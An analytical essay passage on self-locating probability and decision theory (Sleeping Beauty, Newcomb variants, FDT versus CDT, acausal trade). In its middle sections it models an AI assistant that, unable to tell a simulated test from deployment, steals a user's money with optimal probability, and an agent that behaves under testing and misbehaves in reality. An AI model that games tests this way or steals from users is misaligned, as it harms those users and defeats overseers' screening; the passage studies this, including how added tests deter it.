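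The Earth's defenders don't need Dr. Evil's credence that he is the copy to be exactly 50%. If torture would be a hundred times as bad for him as giving up his plan, he should surrender at any credence above 1/101, or just under 1%. Weatherson's objection would help Dr. Evil only if it allowed him a credence below that threshold.

A version of indifference that applies to a person's prior can have more disturbing results. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) considers someone whose evidence favours a theory on which the universe will contain a huge number of simulated minds, most of them sharing her evidence. She has to either reject the theory or believe that she is massively hallucinating, and can't conclude that she is an ordinary person with many simulated duplicates. Believing that she is hallucinating would also undermine her evidence for the theory, which came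 from the world she now thinks is a hallucination.

There may be no correct credence. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) distinguishes pure self-locating uncertainty from a superficial kind. A traveller who wakes on a train and doesn't know the time has only the superficial kind, because she can reason from the timetable and from how long she usually sleeps. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is pure, because he could know every fact about the moon, the replica and the two men in them without learning which man he is. Adlam argues that rationality never dictates a particular credence in pure cases, and that the credences people adopt in them reflect their practical aims.

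### Thirding and halving

Indifference also fails to settle an agent's credences when the number of copies depends on something uncertain. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Thirders think that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings happens on heads. Halvers think it should stay at 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once. Both can accept that if the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely.

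Copying an agent raises the same problem as erasing its memory, and game theorists call both imperfect recall. As Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, the term covers copying because one copy doesn't know what another just knew. An agent that acts first in a simulation and then in reality, and can't tell which is which, is in much the same position as Sleeping Beauty, who wakes twice with no memory of the first waking.

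*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives general formulas for the two views in situations that an agent may be in several times without being able to tell the occasions apart. The probabilities used in these formulas are the ones the agent would calculate before the game starts, given its own plan.

Generalized thirding:

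credence in being at a particular point = P(reaching that point) / (expected number of times in the situation)

Generalized double halving:

credence in a particular course of events = P(that course of events) / P(being in the situation at least once)

The halving formula applies only to courses of events that include the situation, and all others get probability zero. In Sleeping Beauty, each of the three possible awakenings has probability 1/2, so the expected number of awakenings is 3/2. Thirding therefore gives heads a credence of (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3. Beauty is certain to wake at least once, so halving gives (1/2) / 1 = 1/2. This rule is called "double" halving to distinguish it from single halving, which raises the credence in heads to 2/3 when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Under double halving, it stays at 1/2.

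### An assistant that might steal

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, describe an AI assistant that manages a user's money. It gets a payoff of 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the assistant in simulation, and if it steals there, the user never hands over the money and the assistant gets 0. The assistant can't tell the simulation from reality and won't remember having been simulated, so it has to steal with the same probability p in both.

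It passes the test with probability 1 − p. After that it gets 1 if it invests and 3 if it steals, so before anything happens the plan is worth

(1 − p) × [(1 − p) × 1 + p × 3] = (1 − p)(1 + 2p).

Always investing is worth 1 and always stealing is worth 0. The best plan is to steal with probability 1/4, which is worth 3/4 × 3/2 = 9/8.

The assistant loses a lot by not knowing whether it is in the test or in reality. If it knew, it would invest in the test, steal in reality and get 3. Two assistants could also do better by agreeing that one would always invest and the other always steal. If chance decided which of them faced the test, the one that steals would be the real one half the time, so the plan would be worth 3/2. However, copies that run the same program cannot divide the roles this way.

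Suppose the assistant is following the best plan and has just received a request to act. It always acts in the simulation, and it acts in reality with probability 3/4, so it expects to act 7/4 times. Under thirding, its credence that this is the simulation is 1 / (7/4) = 4/7, which leaves 3/7 for reality. To choose what to do, it must also decide whether stealing now means it steals on the other occasion too.

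A CDT assistant treats its other run as fixed. It assigns probability 3/7 to this being reality and 4/7 to this being the simulation. Stealing now gets it 3 in reality and nothing in the simulation, for an expected payoff of 3/7 × 3 = 9/7. Investing now gets it 1 in reality. In the simulation, investing leads to a real run, where the assistant will follow its plan of stealing with probability 1/4 and expect 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 3/2. Investing therefore has an expected payoff of 3/7 × 1 + 4/7 × 3/2 = 9/7, the same as stealing, so the assistant has no reason to change its plan. If its plan were never to steal, stealing just this once would have an expected payoff of 3/2, compared with 1 for investing.

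An EDT assistant treats its choice of p as evidence about both runs. If it uses halving, it keeps the probability it assigned to each course of events before the game, because it was certain to act at least once. It then maximises (1 − p)(1 + 2p), which also gives p = 1/4.

Neither result holds if the belief rules are swapped. The figures below for CDT with halving assume that the assistant splits its credence in each course of events equally among the occasions when it acts.

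| Decision rule | Belief rule | Probability of stealing | Value of the plan beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 25% | 1.125 |
| CDT | Halving | about 19% | about 1.117 |
| EDT | Halving | 25% | 1.125 |
| EDT | Thirding | about 42% | about 1.068 |

EDT with thirding double-counts the cases in which the assistant acts twice, which are the cases in which it passes the test. Thirding gives those cases double weight, and EDT then credits each act with the results of both. CDT credits each act only with its own effects, so it needs the extra weight. Which belief rule makes more money therefore depends on the decision rule, so comparing earnings can't settle the dispute between thirders and halvers.

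Both good pairings, EDT with halving and CDT with thirding, allow the best plan in any single-player game. According to the 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, an agent that follows the best plan will never want to depart from it under EDT with halving, and any plan that passes that test also passes under CDT with thirding. The reverse doesn't hold, so an agent can be satisfied with a bad plan.

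*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. An agent gets 10 for misbehaving in reality and 1 for behaving. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5, then a second with the same probability, and deploys the agent only if it behaves every time. An agent that always misbehaves reaches reality with probability 1/5, so its expected payoff is 2. Under CDT with thirding, it considers behaving just this once. Behaving would get it 1 if this is reality, which has probability 1/5, and an expected payoff of 2 if this is a test, because it could go on misbehaving after passing. The expected payoff of behaving once is therefore 1.8, which is less than 2, so the agent keeps misbehaving. But misbehaving about 45% of the time would have an expected payoff of roughly 2.43. An EDT agent with halving would find that plan,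 because it considers changing its behaviour in every run at once.

EDT with halving can also keep a worse plan if switching to the best one requires changing its choices in two situations that the agent can tell apart, since it considers changing only one choice at a time. In a game from the 2023 paper, such an agent can keep a plan worth 1 when the best plan is worth 5/4.

A tester can use simulation to screen out agents that misbehave and to deter those that want to. In the assistant's case, a second compulsory test would lower the agent's best probability of stealing from 1/4 to zero, so even an agent that wanted to steal would never do it.

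When an agent that forgets its choices faces an opponent, there may be no pair of plans that neither player would want to change. The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues gives an example in which a footballer picks a side before the whistle, forgets her choice, and picks again when she kicks. She can score only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will guard it, and she would do better to switch to the other. If she picks at random both times, her choices often clash, and she would do better to settle on one side.

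### Simulations inside simulations

The user tests the assistant for the user's own benefit, but in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether two agents could use simulations to make each other trustworthy. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 5 while the other agent gets 0.

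In the simplest version, a device simulates the two agents playing the game and shows the result to the real ones. This doesn't produce cooperation, because agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real and defect regardless of what they saw. The simulated agents then have no reason to cooperate either.

In the recursive version, the simulated agents also have the device, and so do the agents they simulate. To keep this finite, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of stopping each time it is about to start another simulation. When it stops, the deepest pair acts without having seen any results. The pair one level up watches them and then acts, the next pair watches both results, and so on, until the real pair has seen the whole sequence and chooses. Only the real pair's choice affects the payoffs. With a 1% chance of stopping, there are 99 simulations on average. A pair that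 has seen twelve results can't tell whether it is the real pair or a simulated pair that another pair is watching.

The nested simulations can be treated as a repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round and reality is the last. After every round there is a 99% chance of another, and only the last round's payoffs count. If we number the rounds from zero, the chance that round k is the last is 0.99ᵏ × 0.01. An infinitely repeated game in which each round counts 1% less than the one before gives its payoffs the same weights. Kovarik and colleagues prove that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

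Cooperation can therefore work as it does between people who keep meeting. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. Let s be the probability that the device agrees to run a simulation. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a credence of 1 − s that it is real. If it is real, defecting gains it 2. If it isn't, every pair above it will see the defection and defect too, so the real agent gets 1 instead of 3. Cooperating is at least as good when

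2s ≥ 2(1 − s),

which means that s must be at least 1/2. With a 1% chance of refusal, defecting has an expected gain of 0.02 and an expected cost of 1.98. For other payoffs, the threshold is the extra amount a lone defector gets compared with mutual cooperation, divided by the extra amount it gets compared with mutual defection. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version with the million-dollar prizes, that is $1,000 / $1,000,000, so even a 0.1% chance of simulation is enough.

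A CDT agent will cooperate here because a real agent may be watching this run and may respond to it. The two agents don't have to think alike, so the argument avoids the dispute between CDT and EDT. A CDT agent still defects against its psychological twin in a separate room, because the twin never sees what it does.

It also avoids most of the dispute between thirders and halvers. An agent knows how many results it has seen before it acts, and at most one pair in the sequence sees exactly twelve. The expected number of times the agent is in that situation therefore equals the probability that this happens at least once, so both formulas give the same credence, sⁿ(1 − s), to being n levels below reality.

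Single halving is an exception. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an ordinary game lasts one round or two, and a player learns that this is the first round. A single halver then assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a second round. The player's memory is perfect and the coin is fair, so this looks more like a fault in single halving than a problem with the simulations.

The device makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Always defecting remains stable, and one agent could extort the other by threatening to defect permanently unless it can sometimes defect unpunished, for example whenever the number of results seen is divisible by ten. A known limit on the number of simulations also prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A pair that has seen the maximum number of results knows it is real and defects. The pair just below expects this and has no reason to cooperate, and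 the same reasoning applies to each pair down to the deepest.

The simulations also have to be convincing. Kovarik and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob each giving a program to a trusted third party, who uses the recursive procedure to decide how much to donate on their behalf. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they can't distinguish the real run from the simulated ones. If the programs instead had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts, the third party would need to build indistinguishable copies of the banks' systems.

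### Does a simulated agent care about the real world?

In the joint simulations, agents care only about real payoffs, even when they are simulated themselves. Elga's defenders instead assume that Dr. Evil cares about his own experiences, so threatening a duplicate with torture works on him. The same threat would have no effect on an agent that wanted only to destroy the real Earth. Anyone who uses simulations to influence an agent therefore needs to know what it would want if it turned out to be simulated.

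In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Radford Neal considers this question for a person in Newcomb's problem. It is like the earlier puzzle, in which a predictor provides $1,000,000 only if it expects the person to leave a visible $1,000, but the box for the million is closed. The person can take the closed box alone or both boxes. Neal defends CDT's usual advice to take both when the predictor relies on statistics about similar people. But he thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts in detail. He assumes such a simulation would be conscious, in which case the person can't know whether she is the simulation.

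If she is simulated, her existence will presumably end soon after she chooses, and she will never spend the money. She could decide not to care what the real participant gets in that case. She would then choose as if she were real, and under CDT she would again take both boxes. Neal finds this attitude bizarre, because the real participant has almost exactly her thoughts and she is never sure that she isn't the real one. He even doubts that the attitude is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future.

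If she does care, taking only the closed box costs the real participant $1,000 if she is real and gains the real participant $1,000,000 if she is simulated. With a credence of 1/2 in each, CDT favours one box by

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Neither number needs to be nearly this high. If she cares as much about the real participant as about herself, she should take one box if her credence in being simulated is above 1/1,001. If her credence is 1/2, she should take one box if, as a simulation, she would value the real participant's money at more than a thousandth of her own. Neal's conclusion therefore holds even if she is quite selfish, but not if she is completely indifferent to the real participant.

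Neal also works out a case in which the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority. If the other simulations are all certain to take one box, a participant can't change the majority, so she may as well take both in case she is real. The best plan is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. It beats always taking one box by only eight cents in expectation, but Neal takes the gain as proof that the real and simulated participants are not one person who must make a single choice. A participant who assigns credence 3/4 to being simulated and reasons causally reaches the same plan from her own perspective, just as the assistant did under CDT with thirding. Each of the three simulations has less influence than a single one would, so whether running more of them strengthens an offer depends on how the simulator uses the results.

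Neal's argument depends on his view of consciousness. Someone who thinks that a simulation would have no experiences can conclude from her own experiences that she is real, and Neal agrees that she should then take both boxes. He also doubts that anyone could simulate a human accurately enough, since quantum physics forbids perfect copying. Copying a program is easy, but it is unclear how many agents result. Neal asks whether two computers running the same AI in identical surroundings contain two conscious beings or one. If they contain two, he asks whether a single machine that performs every operation twice to catch errors also does. An agent needs to know what counts as a copy before it can divide its credence equally among its copies.

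### Could physics supply the probability?

Neal's even split between real and simulated is an assumption, like Elga's. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), an adversarial collaboration, McQueen and Müller argue over whether a theory of the physical world could do better than assume such a split. McQueen believes in an external physical world that observers inhabit. Müller defends Algorithmic Idealism, on which first-person states are fundamental and the physical world emerges from them.

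Müller imagines that someone will scan you tonight and run many slightly altered copies of you on a computer. He argues that current physics doesn't determine whether you should expect to wake up in the simulation. From the outside, the only facts are that there is one of you now and there will be many later, and nobody else could check a probability for which one you will be. Elga's indifference principle would give an answer, but it would have to be added to the physics.

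Müller also thinks indifference gives bad answers. In some models, the universe lasts so long that random fluctuations produce vast numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which briefly have the same thoughts and apparent memories as an ordinary person. If they outnumber ordinary people, indifference implies that you are probably one of them. Your memories of learning physics would then be false, so you would have lost your reason for believing in Boltzmann brains.

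His alternative starts from a "self state", a pattern of information that includes everything about you at a moment, conscious or not. The chance of each possible next state comes from a rule closely related to Solomonoff induction, so continuations that a short program could generate from your current state are more likely. An ordinary afternoon follows from your memories much more simply than suddenly dissolving into radiation does, so you should expect the ordinary afternoon however many Boltzmann brains there are. On this view, running more simulated copies of you wouldn't be enough to make you expect to wake up in a simulation.

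McQueen objects that it is unclear what these chances are chances of. If a self moves from state to state like a soul, then when a surgeon separates the two halves of a brain and puts each in a new body, the self has to go into one and leave the other without a self. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them, and Müller has removed the physical world, which normally does so. Müller replies that he doesn't need a self at all. Physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what they mean, and you can use his to work out what to expect next. The comparison is limited, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment in front of witnesses and count the results.

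McQueen's other objection is that a Boltzmann brain's self state might include unconscious traces of its chaotic surroundings, which would make disintegration the predictable next step. Müller answers that nearly all such brains would be uncorrelated with their surroundings. But he accepts that people can't inspect their whole self state, and that he still has to explain how they should derive their credences from the chances. He also agrees that the meaning of the chances needs more work. McQueen's criticisms don't support indifference, though, because gaps in Müller's rule give no reason to count copies equally.

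Some agents don't need to judge whether they are the simulation. The assistant's best plan came from (1 − p)(1 + 2p), which contains no credence about being the simulation. The assistant cares only about how much it finally gets, so it can compare whole plans without deciding which run it is in. Dr. Evil can't do this if he cares whether he is the man the defenders will torture.

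## Should an agent act as if its own existence were still undecided?

Dr. Evil doesn't know which of two men he is, but both of them exist whatever he decides. Other puzzles connect an agent's choice to whether she would have existed. An agent facing such a choice knows that she exists, just as the woman in Nesov's puzzle knows that the coin landed tails. The dispute is over whether the agent should set that knowledge aside.

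### A maker who creates only one-boxers

*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) describes a game in which Omega shows a woman two boxes, each containing $100. She can take both or only Box B, and her choice will have no other consequences. Omega then tells her that a god called Prometheus made her. Prometheus went through a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only those he guessed would grow up to take just Box B in this game. He was very good at guessing but not perfect.

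Suppose that Prometheus judges 99% of blueprints correctly, whichever choice they lead to. Suppose also that the woman values a life in which she takes one box at $1,000,000 more than never having existed. A life in which she takes both boxes is then worth $1,000,100.

| | Ignoring the fact that she exists | After updating on her existence |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
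| Take both boxes | 0.01 × $1,000,100 = $10,001 | $1,000,100 |

CDT and EDT agents update, so they take both boxes and gain $100. A UDT agent with these values takes only one box. An FDT agent needs to know how Prometheus makes his guesses, and the comparison with evolution shows why.

Refusing to update favours one box only if the woman values having existed. Let x be the amount by which she prefers a life with one box to never having existed. Taking one box is the better policy if

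0.99x > 0.01(x + $100),

which means that x must be more than about $1.02. If she thinks that such a life is no better than never having lived, x is 0 and the policy of taking both is better by $1. If she would rather never have existed, x is negative, and taking both has the added attraction of making her existence less likely. For anyone who does value having existed, Prometheus doesn't need to be nearly so accurate. At 60% accuracy, one box is the better policy whenever x is above $200.

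A commenter on the puzzle argued that UDT recommends taking both boxes. The commenter reasoned that the agent should do what is best for every copy of itself that faces the choice. Every copy that faces it exists, so each would get $200 instead of $100 by taking both. But this reasoning treats the set of copies as fixed, when the agent's policy affects how many worlds contain a copy. The commenter later suspected a mistake of this kind.

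Prometheus might also make his guesses by running a conscious simulation of each person. As in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, even a CDT agent would then have a reason to take one box, provided it cared about the real version of itself. One commenter didn't care whether a real version came to exist, and was content for Prometheus to switch the simulation off. The case is harder when the woman is certain that she isn't simulated.

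A critic of the puzzle, ArisKatsaris, replaced the god with a mother who had a child because she was 99.9% certain it would support the Boston Celtics. ArisKatsaris called it insane that a child who grows up hating the team should have to support them anyway because it values its existence. An updateless agent could face much worse demands, such as self-mutilation. If its maker is right 99% of the time, complying is the better policy as long as the agent loses less by it than 98/99 of what its life is worth to it, and self-mutilation could easily fall within that limit. HonoreDB accepted that parents might have been a better example than the one used later in the essay, and also saw in the argument a possible way to make an AI want to fulfil its creators' intentions.

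### Evolution as the maker

The essay's example is natural selection. You probably wouldn't exist if your ancestors had been disposed not to have children. HonoreDB suggests that anyone who takes one box from Omega should therefore try to have as many descendants as possible. The conclusion is repugnant, since natural selection can also favour cheating, rape and murder, and HonoreDB asked readers to refute it.

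Many commenters replied that evolution doesn't predict anything. Prometheus responded to what the woman herself would do, whereas natural selection responded only to what her ancestors did. One commenter supposed that people have a 95% chance of making the same choice as their parents about whether to have children. Everybody who exists has parents who had children, so the 5% who choose not to have them exist just as surely as the rest.

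HonoreDB answered that the same reasoning would justify taking both boxes in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the chooser can already see the million dollars. A predictor also doesn't need foresight, since Omega could find the past player who most resembles you and fill the box if that player took only one. If the resemblance is close enough, it is hard to see why the advice should change. A critic who rejects the argument about evolution but still favors one-boxing has to show that your ancestors' decisions are connected to yours too weakly or in the wrong way.

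The smoking lesion problem illustrates the wrong kind. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 80% of people with it smoke but only 20% of people without it do. A smoker then has an 80% chance of having the lesion, compared with 20% for a non-smoker. If smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent and cancer costs it $1,000,000, a simple application of EDT gives smoking an expected value of −$799,000 and abstaining −$200,000. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking adds $1,000 whether or not the agent has the lesion. Defenders of EDT question whether such cases would arise. For instance, an agent who has already noticed the urge to smoke may learn nothing more about the lesion from giving in to it.

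In the evolutionary case, genes take the place of the lesion. Some genes make people want large families, so those genes were more likely to reach the present generation. Choosing to have no children is evidence about which genes you carry, but it doesn't change them. Another commenter thought the case was closer to Newcomb's problem, because whatever people's urges, their genes get passed on only if they decide to have children. That is true of the genes you may pass to your children, but the argument doesn't apply to your ancestors, who had already made their decisions.

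An FDT agent would ask whether those ancestors were running its own decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, calls the required connection subjunctive dependence. Two systems are connected in this way when they implement the same mathematical function, so that a different result in one would mean a different result in the other. Your ancestors had never heard of HonoreDB's argument, so they almost certainly had children for reasons other than any it would give you. One commenter described a planet where the argument might work. Conditions there stay almost the same for an immense number of generations, and no generation can leave a message for the next, so each works through the problem afresh. On Earth the connection is probably too weak to matter, although another commenter who believed this admitted not knowing how to calculate it.

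The same test explains why FDT gives no single answer about Prometheus. If he worked out the woman's decision procedure from her blueprint, an FDT agent in her place takes one box. If he looked for a gene that happens to be common among people who take one box, the gene is like the lesion and an FDT agent takes both. Heighn defends this distinction in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 3*, arguing that a lesion merely correlates with the choice, which isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. The LessWrong user omnizoid replies in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra*, defending an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill. The payoffs and the odds can be identical whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm or relies on something else that predicts the result, so omnizoid thinks the agent should do the same thing in both cases. The difference Heighn describes is real,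 but the puzzle doesn't specify whether reading a blueprint is more like running the woman's algorithm or more like checking for a lesion.

### The miserable parent

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Procreation, which doesn't involve a god. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable, though he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that his father would have had none, so an FDT follower in his position has children. A CDT follower takes his existence as given, has no children and lives happily.

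In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values a life without children at $1,000,000, a life with them at $100,000 and never existing at $0. Heighn also assumes that an FDT follower's father makes the same choice as his son with probability 0.99.

| | FDT follower | CDT follower |
|---|---|---|
| Have children | 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 | $100,000 |
| Have none | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

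Each man chooses the better option in his own column, and the CDT follower ends up far happier.

One objection is that the father had a father too. If the men in the family would have children only when their own existence depended on it, the first man in the line would have had none, and the family would have ended with him. A commenter under Schwarz's essay concluded that no FDT follower could face this problem. Schwarz replied that the man only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, which needn't be true. This removes the contradiction, but doubts about the father also weaken the case for having children. If the man would have existed anyway had his father faced a different choice, then with Heighn's other figures, he should have children under FDT only if he is more than 91% sure that his father faced the same choice.

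Heighn mainly objects that Procreation is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares count a dilemma as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that dilemma. In Procreation, the outcome also depends on which theory the man follows. An FDT follower's existence is at stake because his father followed FDT, while a CDT follower can make the same choice without that risk. Heighn says one could just as easily penalise CDT by giving the man a father who followed CDT. FDT followers would then have no children and be happy, and CDT followers would almost certainly not exist.

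The reversed case isn't quite symmetrical, however. A father who followed CDT would have had no children, so a son who follows FDT would hardly ever be born to him either. If we assume that the son exists anyway, he will have no children and be equally happy whether he follows FDT or CDT.

Heighn's amended version, Procreation*, is a better test. In it, the father follows the same decision procedure as his son, whatever that is. Nearly all the possible FDT followers exist and are miserable, while only one in a hundred of the possible CDT followers exists, and he is happy. If we count everyone who might have existed, FDT has the higher expected value, because with the figures above the policy of having children is worth $99,000 and the policy of having none is worth $10,000. If we compare only the men who exist, each CDT follower is $900,000 better off.

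Schwarz doubts that an appeal to fairness could ever settle the matter, because the theories disagree about what an outcome depends on. A defender of CDT can call even the ordinary Newcomb's problem unfair, since a person's payout depends partly on what is already in the closed box, which she can't control.

### Judging policies or judging acts

A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected to Procreation* on the grounds that the man already exists. He may be unsure how many branches of a larger universe contain someone like him, but he knows he is alive in this one. To prefer having children, he would have to care about those other branches.

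In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid gives a starker example. A creator makes only people who it expects will cut off their own legs, which does them no good. omnizoid thinks it would be absurd for such a person to do this once she exists. Heighn accepts that an FDT follower would cut off her legs if the creator's predictions are almost perfect and she prefers life without legs to never existing. Her decision procedure runs twice, first in the creator's head and then in her own, and if the first run had resulted in a refusal, the creator would not have made her.

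Heighn also denies that asking what kind of agent to be differs from asking what to do, because an agent can do something only by having a decision procedure that does it. Heighn concludes that if it is wise to be an agent that does X, it is wise to do X. This shows that the act and the disposition occur together, but not that a reward for having the disposition is also a reason to perform the act.

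A commenter on the debate quoted an example from Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and he begs the robber to carry on, so threats no longer work. Taking the drug seems rational even though he acts irrationally under its influence. Someone on Heighn's side could answer that the man needed the drug only because he couldn't trust himself to ignore the threat without it.

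The opposing argument doesn't settle the question either. According to omnizoid, people make decisions only after they exist, and from then on there is no chance that they won't have existed, whatever they do. This is correct about the effects of the act, but Heighn never claimed that cutting off a leg today causes a creator to have made someone years ago. Treating the lack of an effect as decisive assumes CDT's view that acts should be judged by their effects.

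In counterfactual mugging, both sides agree that the woman should commit to paying if she gets the chance before the toss. The people Prometheus makes never get that chance, because they don't exist until after he has decided, when a commitment comes too late. The closest substitute is to imagine an engineer choosing a decision rule for an agent that Prometheus has yet to judge. If the engineer wants the agent to exist, the obvious choice is a rule that takes one box. Schwarz accepts that it is sensible to ask which rule the engineer should choose, but he thinks this is a different question from what an agent should do once it faces a choice.

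### Can never having existed be worse for someone?

The case for taking one box depends entirely on x, the amount by which the woman prefers her life to never having existed. HonoreDB notes that some people would hate to die but wouldn't mind never having lived. Fear of death is therefore weak evidence about x, since taking both boxes doesn't kill anyone.

The woman Prometheus created can prefer a world that contains her to one that doesn't, just as she can prefer a world in which her favourite painting was never destroyed. Some commenters thought that a preference for having existed made no sense, because nobody can reward or punish a person who doesn't exist. If Prometheus had thrown her blueprint away, nobody would have suffered the loss. But the updateless calculation requires only a ranking of worlds, so it works even if nobody suffers.

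The ranking can also come from ethics. A commenter pointed out that a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of happiness, would take one box, while an average utilitarian would take both. The first claim holds if Prometheus's creations are happy and don't take the place of other people. If Prometheus would otherwise have put an equally happy child in the same womb, an impartial judge has no reason to care which of them was born. Another commenter observed that refusing to have as many children as possible doesn't feel like wronging the children one might have had, which suggests that most people give merely possible lives little weight.

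Someone might value only what happens to her, as the person now making the choice. Philosophers call such values indexical because what they refer to depends on who holds them and when. A commenter on omnizoid's essay proposed that much of the dispute arises because people who take one box care about every version of themselves equally, while people who take both care only about the version they find themselves to be. On that reading, the two sides can disagree without either reasoning badly.

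Wei Dai thought this was a fair point and a large part of why people find updateless theories counterintuitive. A UDT agent can value some copies of itself more than others, but those values must stay fixed whichever copy it turns out to be. He disagreed that the dispute was mostly about words. Humans seem to have indexical values, but an agent that combined them with CDT would want to get rid of both as soon as it could modify itself. He called what to do about this a big open problem.

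Heighn disagreed with both of them, because FDT is a way of choosing and contains no values of its own. In the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, an FDT agent cooperates even if it cares nothing for its twin. The commenter accepted that example but said the case was different, because each twin gains from the cooperation, whereas a woman who leaves $100 behind gets nothing for it that she doesn't already have.

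### If the maker is never wrong

If Prometheus is 99% accurate, a few people who take both boxes exist and we can ask how they fare, but if he is never wrong, none exist. One commenter argued that, except in cases where somebody punishes people for following FDT itself, the situations in which FDT followers do worse are impossible when predictions are perfect and rare when they are not. Schwarz replied that he had always meant the predictors to be fallible. He also prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however likely each is to arise, and by that standard the rarity of his examples doesn't count against them.

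Perfect prediction also creates a problem for an agent that updates on its own existence. If the woman's policy is to take both boxes, her probability of existing is zero, so her expected winnings given that policy and her existence are again 0/0. A CDT agent can avoid the division by holding the past fixed and noting that two boxes contain $100 more than one. But when it supposes that she takes both, it imagines Prometheus making a mistake, which the puzzle rules out.

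An updateless agent doesn't have this problem because a policy can specify a choice for a situation that never arises. If her policy is to take both boxes, Prometheus never creates her and Omega never offers her the boxes. But she must then treat her situation, including the evidence that she exists, as something her choice could still make impossible. One commenter refused to do this and would take both boxes even if the creator were an omniscient Omega. The commenter said that this choice would show that Omega was wrong, and that if the puzzle ruled that out, it was paradoxical from the start.

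## Can an agent be bound by a bargain made before it existed?

In Prometheus's game, the woman who loses out by taking one box is also the one who benefits from existing. A pre-existence bargain, by contrast, involves at least two possible agents with different aims. Before it was settled which of them would exist, each would have agreed to do something for the other if it came to exist. An agent that exists then has to decide whether to keep a promise it never actually made.

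In the most ambitious version, every possible agent is a party to the bargain. An agent that comes to exist serves a mixture of all possible agents' values, weighted by a universal prior, and doesn't give its own values extra weight just because it exists.

### The argument from profit

In *Acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) argues that no agent profits from joining such a bargain. The arguments for joining resemble those for FDT, which he accepts, but he thinks the resemblance is superficial. Part of the case for FDT is that CDT is unstable, because a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem will, if it can, turn itself into an agent that takes one box.

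Counterfactual mugging gives an agent a similar reason to change, provided it thinks of the game before the toss, and Armstrong expects any reasonable agent to change early. If the agent first hears of the game when Omega announces tails, it no longer gains anything by changing, and he thinks it should keep its $100. He also imagines Omega replacing the coin with the claim that 17 × 19 = 323. An agent might be unsure of this for a moment and could use that moment to commit to paying, but it would do better to work out the product.

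An agent can't commit itself before it exists, as with the people Prometheus made. Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that there was an even chance of somebody else being born in your place, with values you find stupid. Armstrong writes that "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late," because you gain nothing by serving those values now, and promising to serve them wouldn't have benefited you at any point in your life.

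He adds that even if some abstract argument showed that an FDT agent ought to honour the bargain, an agent that refused would never have a reason to change its mind. Humans aren't ideal FDT agents, so neither they nor any agents they build need to honour it.

This shows that refusing is stable, but honouring the bargain can be stable too. A UDT agent whose prior gave weight to the other person's birth keeps judging policies by that prior, so it has no reason to change either. Stability therefore counts against CDT but doesn't decide between these two agents. Armstrong's case rests on measuring profit from the agent's first moment. This is a natural starting point because nobody could have made the choice earlier, but a defender of UDT would say that the relevant prior needn't be one the agent ever held.

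### How the prior changes the terms

Suppose Alice wants theorems and Bob wants sculptures. Each, if they exist, can give up 1 unit of what they want to make r units of what the other wants. They can't observe each other, so each must decide whether to give without knowing whether the other exists. Assume each predicts the other well enough that either both have a policy of giving or neither does.

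The calculation also requires Alice to care about theorems even in worlds where she is absent, so that she would rather have Bob produce some there than have none produced. Bob must care about sculptures in the same way.

If Alice updates on her existence, she is certain to lose 1 unit and gains r units only if Bob exists as well. Giving is worthwhile for her when

r × P(Bob exists, given that Alice exists) > 1.

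With r = 10, this threshold is 10%, the same as in the trade between T and S, who valued time and space. Bob faces the same condition with the names exchanged.

Before updating, Alice counts the cost only in worlds that contain her and the benefit in every world that contains Bob. Writing P(Alice) and P(Bob) for their prior probabilities of existing, the expected gains are

Alice: r × P(Bob) − P(Alice)

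Bob: r × P(Alice) − P(Bob).

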